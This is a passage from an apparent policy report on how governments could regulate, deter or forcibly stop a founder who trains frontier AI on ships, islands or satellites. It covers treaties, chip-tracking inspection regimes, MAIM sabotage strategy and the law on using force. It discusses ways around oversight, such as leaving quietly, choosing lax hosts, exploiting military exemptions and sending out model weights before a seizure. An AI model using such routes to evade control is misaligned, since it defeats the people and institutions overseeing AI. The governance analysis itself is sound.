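A government could also act faster when a company embarrassed it. In December 1895 about 500 men, mostly police of Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, invaded the Transvaal, an independent republic. They surrendered within days. A London court jailed their leader, Leander Starr Jameson, in 1896. The British government took control of the company's armed forces but let the company continue to administer Rhodesia.

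The founder differs from these companies in two ways. First, the companies had charters, and governments protected them because they were useful. A founder who rejects all governments is more like the interlopers, merchants who traded in the East India Company's area without permission. The company seized their ships, and the Crown sided with the company. The second difference favours the founder. Britain could rely on the ambitions and loyalties of the company's officers, including their wish to retire to England, but a government would have no such influence over automated weapons that obeyed only the founder.

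### What a founder loses by leaving

An AI developer would give up most of its political protection by leaving its home country. At home, officials may need its products, as the Pentagon needed Claude. Its workers vote, and its investors know politicians. Its government may also defend it abroad, as the US government defended American social media companies when it criticised Australia's rules for them.

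Courts also protect developers from governments. Anthropic won its California case partly because the government had punished it for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond. A founder who remained an American citizen would keep constitutional rights abroad. But the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have none, so a founder who renounced citizenship and registered the company elsewhere would lose the protections Anthropic relied on.

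In return, the founder would escape some oversight. Officials could no longer serve a demand for documents at the office, and outside researchers would not spend six days there. Staff on a ship would find it harder to talk to a journalist or a regulator. These losses would mainly reduce a government's already weak ability to understand the project. The founder would escape few binding safety rules, because American safety rules are still mostly voluntary.

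Moving to a remote site weakens a founder's political protection more than it weakens oversight if the founder leaves openly and has no customers. Officials would know where the site was and would lose little by acting against it. Doing so would also be more popular than taking on a company with millions of customers.

The balance is different for a founder who leaves quietly, because the loss of oversight matters from the first day of training, while political protection matters only once a government is considering action. If officials took as long as they did in the Medicare case, the founder would have about three months before any minister had to make a decision.

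A company that moved its computers somewhere remote but kept its government customers could be hard both to inspect and to confront. SpaceX may come close to this if it builds Starmind, because officials would find it hard to inspect a satellite and the Pentagon would still be buying the company's launches and communications. The United States would have ample legal authority over SpaceX, but exercising it would risk services that its own forces use.

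## Could treaties close the gaps?

A founder who avoids powerful governments may still need a weak one to register a ship, approve a launch or lease an island. A treaty could oblige every government to refuse, but the founder would need only one government to agree.

### The holdout problem

Suppose 190 states agree not to host unregulated AI, and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. If each state is 99.9% reliable, that chance rises to 83%, which still leaves about a one-in-six chance that at least one state will break its promise.

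These figures are misleading because they treat every state as equally useful to the founder. A small island state could lease a site, but it could not make the chips or keep a foreign navy away. If only ten states can supply or protect a project of this size, the chance that all ten comply is about 90%.

The calculation also assumes that each government decides alone, but most of them watch the great powers and their own main trading partners. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the great powers enforce the ban, and that each state is 99.9% likely to comply if they do and 82% likely if they don't. Each state's overall chance of complying is still 99%, but the chance that all 190 comply is now 79%.

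On the other hand, the founder can pick the most willing government and pay it. A fee of $100 million a year would be about 3% of the price of the chips, and more than Tuvalu's annual GDP. If the first host faced no consequences, other states might offer better terms.

Nauru, another Pacific island state, once made money in a similar way. By the late 1990s it had licensed about 400 offshore banks that had no real presence there. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, blacklisted Nauru, and the next year it told its members to take countermeasures. Nauru abolished the offshore banks and came off the list in 2005. The pressure took five years to work, but the founder might need a host for only a few months.

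How much one holdout matters depends on how AI gives people power. If rival projects stay within a few months of one another, other states could probably tolerate one rogue project, as they have tolerated a few extra nuclear powers. But if the first project to reach superintelligence could dominate everyone else, a treaty would have to stop every rogue project to succeed.

### How treaties reach private people

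A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so it reaches people like the founder through national law. It can require members to license an activity, make unlicensed activity a crime, and prosecute offenders. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member to apply its criminal ban on chemical weapons to its citizens anywhere in the world. Under the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking, a member that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite the suspect or pass the case to its prosecutors.

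An AI treaty with both rules would apply to the founder and most of the fifty staff on the high seas, and would make it risky for them to land in any member state. The founder could become a citizen of a non-member, but would struggle to find fifty qualified people willing to do the same.

The UN Security Council can also impose duties on states that never agreed to them. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to running a network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through private firms in several countries. That April, the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Members must also guard related materials and control their export. The resolution binds members under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so no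 state had to ratify it. In principle, this solves the problem of states refusing to join a treaty, because a resolution needs only nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members.

Nearly every state has since reported to the committee that oversees the resolution, and many have passed laws they lacked before. But the resolution calls for "appropriate effective" laws without defining them, and the committee has no power to inspect sites or punish a state that does little. Some poorer states still have weak export controls. The resolution also did not get Pakistan to hand over Khan. Pakistan had pardoned him two months before the vote and never let foreign investigators question him.

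### Certification and nuclear inspection

Trager, Harack and colleagues explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that aviation and shipping rely on commercial pressure to enforce standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits whether each member state supervises its airlines properly. It cannot ground an aircraft, but other governments can use its standards to decide which airlines to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration also makes its own assessments. It downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023.

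States that fail an audit can also get help. After the organisation found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, who then fixed it. The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and foreign ports may delay or detain the ships of a state that falls short. But tankers with false flags still find buyers for their oil.

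Like port inspection, certification gives other states little leverage over a cluster that never has to enter their territory, so they would have to put pressure on the host's wider trade.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies more on inspection. Its 191 parties include five recognised nuclear powers, which promise not to help others get the bomb. The rest promise not to build one and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are still only nine. The treaty probably helped, although American promises to defend allies also gave many states less reason to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The treaty did little about private suppliers,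 which is why Khan could use firms in member states.

| Precedent | Pressure on a state that fails | What a similar AI rule would do to the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Questions from a committee | Oblige every UN member, including the flag state, to ban the project, with little checking |
| Aviation and shipping certification | Lost business for its airlines or ships | Make hosting expensive for the state, but cost the founder little before the first sale |
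| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections, then referral to the Security Council | Send inspectors to the site, unless the host stayed out of the treaty or left it |

### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation model to civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies, after checking that each state had adopted common safety standards and could enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and AI models to those states.

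To be certified, a state might have to license the development of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would submit details of the training method, data and hardware in advance, and regulators could check that the training ran on that hardware. Data centres would account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. The founder's site would have 67 times the threshold number of chips and exceed the training threshold in less than a day.

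A state without enough engineers could ask the new organisation to inspect its companies on its behalf. This would help a country such as Rwanda supervise a foreign company's satellites.

The trade bans could be a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. In most treaties, each member would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to others. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to make a political effort to prevent it. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, the others might weaken the rule or abandon the arrangement.

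They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade or finance provisions did better. This supports their approach, but not conclusively, because states may accept trade penalties mainly where they already agree. In that case, the agreement would explain some of the success.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can check the papers for a timber shipment, but they couldn't tell a medicine designed with the founder's model from any other medicine. Importers would have to trace the AI used by every firm in the supply chain, and some of those firms would lie. Like other limits on sales, the ban would also hardly affect a founder who was still training a model.

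The export ban would matter much more, if it took effect before the founder bought the chips. No state governs the high seas, so there would be no government to certify. Members could treat any destination without a certified regulator as uncertified, which would stop exporters from shipping chips directly to a barge. The founder would then have to smuggle the chips in or deceive a certified state.

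### A draft ban on superintelligence

Other proposals would stop the most dangerous development altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that fears superintelligence would kill everyone, has since published a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that could halt development for decades.

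The draft sets three limits on training. The table shows how quickly different clusters would reach them, using MIRI's assumption that the chips do fast, low-precision arithmetic at half their maximum speed. That speed is about two and a half times the one assumed elsewhere for the founder.

| Operations | Rule above this level | 16 H100 chips | The founder's 67,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | New training needs approval and monitoring | 7 days | 2.5 minutes |
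| 10²³ | No further training of existing models | 73 days | 25 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | No new training | 2 years | 4 hours |

The limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing each run between the lower and upper limits for new training. Developers could use only methods on an approved list.

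To enforce these limits, members would gather nearly all AI chips into places that inspectors can watch. Any linked group with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Members would list the location and type of every chip in these groups, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. Before moving chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They might also require slow connections between chips, which would let a site run existing models but make large training runs impractical.

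The draft restricts research as well as chips. If training methods kept improving at about the rate Epoch AI estimated, one H100 could do the work of 16 in less than three years. Scher and colleagues warn that even home computers could eventually become dangerous. Members would therefore ban research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, but allow research on uses such as medical diagnosis.

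Under the draft treaty, members could request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block the inspection of a site on its own territory or an ally's. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries continue their own intelligence work and see everything the treaty's technical staff learn.

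A state outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The same ban covers "entities outside a Party State", which would include a founder on a barge. Members could then use sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, and the draft permits force as a last resort. Since only members could own large clusters, the ban also gives states a reason to join.

Each member would have to apply the rules to everything within its jurisdiction, which on an ordinary reading includes ships flying its flag and satellites on its register. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A cluster on a ship in the middle of the Pacific would probably fail that test, and one on a satellite certainly would, so members might have to forbid both.

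Scher and colleagues think nearly all other states would follow if the United States and China led. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. If these rough guesses are right, an agreement between the two governments would gain useful time even if some states refused to join.

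*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises the argument for a similar treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The paper finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that superintelligence is dangerous, but give much less argument that a treaty is the best response or that governments must adopt one now. Someone who accepted the danger could still prefer national licensing or a shorter pause. Scher and colleagues reply that regulators do not know how to make superintelligence safe either, and that five years might not be enough to find out.

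### What governments have agreed so far

No treaty like these exists. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI in September 2024. It requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but lets each government choose how to address risks from private companies. It excludes national defence and generally does not cover research on systems that nobody can use yet. A founder who only trained a model would therefore face few duties under it, even in a member state. The convention has no special rules for ships, offshore platforms or satellites.

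In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules.

The United States and China have moved faster. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also announce a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state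 outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese state agency Xinhua quoted Xi more generally on keeping AI "under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the other accounts do not confirm this.

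Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other about a suspicious project at sea, which might stop one from mistaking it for the other's secret programme. But the announcements create no duty to act against such a project, and the two governments remain rivals. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes major disagreements over chips and export controls.

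The treaties that apply beyond national territory, such as those on the law of the sea and outer space, have no rules for AI models. The newest, an agreement on protecting marine life in the high seas, took effect in January 2026. It may require a member to study how a ship used for computing under its flag would affect the ocean, but it does not cover the AI model on board.

### Can treaties move fast enough, and can anyone check them?

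That marine agreement came into force twenty years after UN members began formal discussions on it in 2006. The founder could train several generations of models in far less time, and a treaty based on today's chips might be out of date before governments ratified it.

Governments can act faster when fewer of them have to agree. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for it. That same year, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands signed agreements with the United States about ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Under Liberia's agreement, American officers may board such a ship if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours. Similar agreements for computing ships would cover the three largest flags of convenience without a global treaty. The founder could look for another registry, but each new agreement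 would leave fewer to choose from.

Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of states and settling the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. These ideas would speed up the later stages, but governments would still have to want an agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not currently want one this strict.

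Verification may be harder to speed up. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. MIRI's draft has far stronger checks, but Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They cite an estimate that reliable monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to visit the chips.

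The founder's full cluster, at more than 4,000 times the draft's limit, is a much easier target. A treaty is less likely to stop a founder who only runs an open model on a few dozen chips. That would still break the 16-chip rule, but inspectors might never find the site. A treaty could therefore restrict training new models more effectively than using existing ones, and it becomes less useful as existing models become more dangerous.

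### Exemptions and competition for developers

States rarely let others inspect their most secret work. Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence projects from their scheme, as the aviation convention excludes military aircraft. The founder could exploit this exemption by finding a host that declared the cluster part of its armed forces. The host would then be accountable for a military project and the founder would lose some independence, but civilian inspectors could not examine the cluster.

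Trager and colleagues defend the exemption by arguing that private companies do most of the leading work and that military talks would be slow, so governments could first test their methods on civilian AI. The MIRI draft covers military data centres, though it allows less intrusive checks there. Including them closes more of the gap but gives governments another reason not to sign.

States may also weaken their rules to attract developers, as ship registries and tax havens do to attract business. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) describes the United States and China as each willing to sacrifice regulation to win an AI race. He thinks this rivalry has reduced international cooperation to weak declarations of principle.

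Abiri argues that the sacrifice brings little advantage, because rivals quickly copy any gain. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But Epoch AI's comparisons show that a small gap in test scores can still mean a delay of months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. That may be true for a company that wants customers and bank loans, but it would be unlikely to persuade a founder who left their country to avoid oversight.

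Tax law offers a model for making lax rules less profitable. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals. If a tax haven charges a company 5%, another country can collect the remaining 10%, so the company gains much less by moving. Similarly, Trager and colleagues' import ban would make a lax host less attractive to developers that want to sell abroad. But in January 2026 the countries in the tax agreement exempted groups with American parent companies from its main cross-border charges. A powerful state might demand similar treatment for its AI companies.

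### Who would control the inspectors?

A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could itself become dangerous. Under MIRI's draft, it would know where nearly all the world's AI chips were and could demand copies of models trained under its supervision. Its council might be able to switch chips off remotely, and officials could track where former AI researchers work. If the United States and China both misused these powers, the other members could not outvote them. A future government might also use the monitoring system to control which companies and political groups could have AI.

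Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the alternative is worse. They expect that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. To reduce the risk of abuse, they suggest limiting the body's authority to a narrow purpose, sharing control among several states and making its work transparent. The American and Chinese vetoes would make it harder for either government to use the body against the other, but would give less protection to smaller states, which would depend on both governments' restraint.

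The organisation Trager and colleagues propose would have less power, because national regulators would usually deal with the companies and the organisation would mainly check the regulators. This arrangement would also limit the number of outsiders who saw commercial secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about other countries' nuclear technology.

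A treaty aimed only at remote developers would need even less central power. Members could agree to license large clusters on ships and satellites under their control, refuse chips to unlicensed sites, and prosecute their own citizens who worked there. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the Security Council disagree about much of AI policy but share an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them. Those governments could therefore agree more easily on rules for remote developers than on rules for one another. Such a treaty would still let the largest American and Chinese developers continue their work.

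## Could states deter or stop a remote project by force?

A founder might ignore a treaty or find a host country that never signed one. States could then threaten force and hope the founder gave up, or seize or destroy the cluster.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it less attractive. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens penalties, such as sanctions against an invader, that would leave the other side worse off even if the act succeeded. In deterrence by denial, the state makes the act more likely to fail, for example by arming the country its rival might invade.

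A threat of punishment deters an act if the probability of a response times the loss it would cause exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the founder expects, before buying any chips, to gain $10 billion from the project, and states threaten a $5 billion fine. The founder would go ahead even if the fine were certain. Now suppose states threaten to seize the cluster instead. The founder would then lose the $5 billion spent on it and gain nothing. If p is the probability of seizure, the founder has reason to give up when 5p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above two-thirds.

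A founder who valued success at $1 trillion would give up only if the probability of seizure were above 99.5%, which no navy can guarantee. But denial can still work when deterrence fails, because seizing the site stops the work there regardless of how much the founder hoped to gain.

Deterrence also has conditions that this calculation leaves out. According to MIRI's list, the other side must know which act will trigger a response and believe that the state can and will respond, and the state must be able to detect the act. The other side must also be weighing costs and benefits.

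A private developer differs from a state in several of these respects. A state has cities, territory and an economy that an enemy can threaten, whereas a founder who has moved their money and stopped travelling has little to lose except the cluster, their freedom and their life. But the founder has no army to hit back with, no allies with a duty to help, and no right to non-intervention, the rule that states must stay out of one another's internal affairs. The founder therefore has good reason to believe a threat of force, but may not care enough about it to be deterred. Threats may work better on the fifty staff, who stand to gain much less from the project.

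### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterring AI projects concerns rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their view, a rival that controlled superintelligence might develop weapons that other states could not resist, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it is already the default.

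The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks, then bomb the data centres or the power plants that supply them. It could then threaten things unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also mentions attacks on chip supply chains. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to stop.

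On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's region there, and that a nearby explosion damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the Gulf, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted for its role in supporting enemy forces, but Georgia Tech considers that less clear. The strikes show that cheap drones can shut down an ordinary data centre. They are weaker evidence of whether a government would bomb one in peacetime to stop a training run.

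For MAIM to be stable, each side needs to see enough of its rival's projects and be able to damage them. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each step, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also advise against fortifying data centres, because rivals could see that as preparation for a bid for dominance. The founder's barge already meets several of these conditions, since it is far from any city, cannot be buried and is within reach of a navy.

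Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely MAIM is to work between the United States and China. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. A private developer could not threaten a world war, but even if the last step were certain, the other two would limit the result to 42%, so much of the doubt is about whether a government would recognise the danger and act effectively.

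Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect MAIM to restrain terrorists. When he released *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks wrote that powerful nations can deter each other but that non-state actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence". The paper recommends limiting what these actors can do instead of trying to change what they want. States would track advanced chips as they track nuclear material, protect model weights from theft, and have AI companies build in safeguards against misuse.

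If that is right, states have to rely mainly on stopping chips and weights from reaching a remote developer, and on seizing the cluster if that fails. The founder is a better target for seizure than a terrorist cell, because a 100-megawatt site is large, expensive and hard to move quickly. A person running an open model on a few dozen chips is much more like the terrorist cell.

### Objections to MAIM

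Critics have questioned whether MAIM would work between great powers, but some of their objections are weaker when the target is a private developer.

Much of the debate concerns red lines, the acts that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. MIRI replies that this leaves too little time to respond, and that a rival could reach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence. It adds that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating it would have to be.

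MIRI would prefer an earlier red line that is easier to check, such as a concentration of advanced chips. Such a line would work well against remote developers. States could announce that they will seize any large cluster outside their jurisdiction unless its owner lets inspectors in. They could not make the same threat to each other, because each wants large clusters of its own.

Poor visibility is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and buildings reveal little about new training methods, and that DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials. A government might miss a breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud service for a superintelligence project and attack it. If both sides fear a mistaken attack, each may be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come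 from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

A state might accept weaker evidence against a private site because it would face fewer consequences for a mistake. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a privately owned medicine factory in Sudan. Officials said the factory was linked to nerve gas, but their evidence later looked weak. The United States suffered few consequences, while Sudan lost an important source of medicines. A navy might likewise destroy the founder's cluster and later find that it was harmless.

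Even a well-aimed attack may only delay a state's project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a country can rebuild data centres or move its training to other sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest projects need billions of dollars of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide or bury, and depend on fragile supply chains. The founder has one cluster and might not be able to buy another, so an attack that would delay a US project by six months could end the founder's.

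Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) raises a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having rivals destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. A founder who would lose $5 billion of chips either way has equally little reason. States could change this by offering better terms for surrender, such as permission to sell the chips and protection from prosecution.

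Wildeford and Delaney also doubt China would dare to attack American data centres. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. These fears apply to the founder only if a powerful state protects the project. A founder under Russian or Chinese protection would be much safer from American attack but would have to accept the protector's control.

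Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, one of MAIM's critics, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relying on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Restraint and assurances depend on the other side's cooperation, which a founder who rejects all governments may not give. Resilience would help against any developer, including one that nobody had found.

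### When states may use force

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. An unflagged barge is not a state, so this ban does not directly protect it. But the people aboard have a right to life. In the Saiga case, the law-of-the-sea tribunal held that officers must avoid force as far as possible and use no more than is reasonable and necessary. A navy that had grounds to stop the barge should therefore try to board or tow it before firing.

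If the ship is registered, the flag state can also object. In 1929 the US Coast Guard sank the I'm Alone, a Canadian ship smuggling alcohol, in the Gulf of Mexico after a two-day chase. Arbitrators found that the deliberate sinking was unjustified. The United States apologised, paid Canada $25,000, and compensated the captain and crew.

Governments sometimes use force despite legal objections. Starting in September 2025, American forces destroyed boats they said were carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. The UN human rights chief said the attacks broke international law, but they continued.

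A founder who attacked a state could give it a right to self-defence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed that right even though al-Qaeda was a private group. Lawyers still disagree about whether an attack by a private group creates this right if no state was behind it, and whether the attacked state may strike the group inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it.

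Before an attack has happened, states have a much weaker case. The usual test comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Training a model would rarely meet this standard. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was not yet operating. International law does not yet treat a state's pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it could count as one, and expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes.

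States have created exceptions for other dangers. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. The Royal Air Force bombed the wreck to burn its oil, and Liberia did not protest. Two years later, states agreed on a convention that lets a coastal state intervene on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution. They could write a similar rule for dangerous AI, though officials would find the danger from a model harder to judge than an oil slick.

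The Security Council can also authorise force against private groups. In 2008, with the Somali government's consent, it allowed states to pursue pirates in Somali waters and later on land. In May 2012 European helicopters destroyed pirates' boats on a Somali beach. The Council could authorise similar action on an island whose government wanted help removing the founder, unless one of the five permanent members vetoed it.

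### Ships, islands and satellites

How much force a state would need, and whom else it would harm, depends on where the founder has put the cluster.

| Location | How states could stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ship or barge | Board it, tow it away or stop its fuel | Surprising the staff before they send out the weights |
| Island under a sovereign | Persuade the host to act, or land troops | The host's consent and its allies |
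| Satellites | Seize ground stations, jam signals or destroy the satellites | The number of satellites, and debris |
| Mars settlement | Stop cargo flights, or send weapons | Months of travel and many civilians |

A ship is the easiest target. At 20 knots, a warship could cover 3,000 nautical miles in just over six days, and the fifty staff could do little to stop marines from boarding. An attacker could also force the chips to shut down within minutes by damaging the cooling pumps, without sinking the ship.

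The staff might also be able to save the model quickly. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link, so if they saw the warship coming, they could have copies on several continents before it arrived. To prevent this, a navy would have to cut the ship's communications first or arrive without warning. Even then it might be too late, because the founder could have been sending out copies every week.

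On an island, the host state's police could make the arrests. If the host state refused, another state would have to enter its territory without permission, as the United States did in Pakistan in May 2011 to kill Osama bin Laden. Pakistan protested but did not fight. A tiny state with no army could do even less, unless a larger country had promised to defend it.

Satellites are harder to attack because there are so many of them, 400 to 725 for the founder's cluster alone. An interceptor normally destroys one satellite, and no country has tested an attack on hundreds. SpaceX has approval for up to a million Starmind satellites. At that scale, an attacker could destroy thousands and leave most of the system working.

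The debris would also hurt the attacker. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at an altitude of about 860 kilometres, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces, many of which are still in orbit. A Russian test in November 2021, at about 480 kilometres, produced more than 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their spacecraft. If each of 400 satellites broke into 1,500 trackable pieces, the total would be 600,000, more than ten times what surveillance networks track today. Collisions could then produce more debris, which would hit more satellites.

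Debris from a destroyed satellite clears much faster at low altitudes. When the United States shot down a failing spy satellite at about 250 kilometres in 2008, nearly all the debris burned up within months. But the founder has little reason to fly so low, because satellites there would soon fall out of orbit. The threat of debris would also do more to deter countries that depend on space. The United States would endanger thousands of its own satellites by attacking, while North Korea would have almost nothing to lose.

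A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once, but it would also damage satellites that don't belong to the target. An American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962 damaged or destroyed about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Britain's first.

States would do better to attack the connection with Earth. In February 2022, an hour before invading Ukraine, Russia hacked a satellite internet network run by Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of users' modems without affecting the satellite. Police could raid the founder's ground stations, and armed forces could jam the radio links. The model might keep running in orbit, but it could do little harm on Earth while nobody could communicate with it. Laser links are much harder to jam, so police would have to find the receivers, which could be small.

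### Mars and the pressure to strike first

A weapon aimed at Mars would face the same launch windows and long journey as a cargo ship, so the settlers might have months of warning. Damage to their air or power supply could kill everyone, which would make it hard for a state to disable only the computers.

Governments on Earth could more easily stop the cargo flights, but only until the settlers could supply themselves. A government that feared what the settlers were building would therefore have a reason to act before then, and the settlers would have a reason to hide how close they were to independence.

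Some people go further and argue that an independent Mars would eventually lead to a war of annihilation. They reason that the long communication delay would make the societies on Earth and Mars drift apart, first in culture and then in technology. After centuries, neither society could know what weapons the other had, but each would know that the other could destroy it without warning, so one would attack first.

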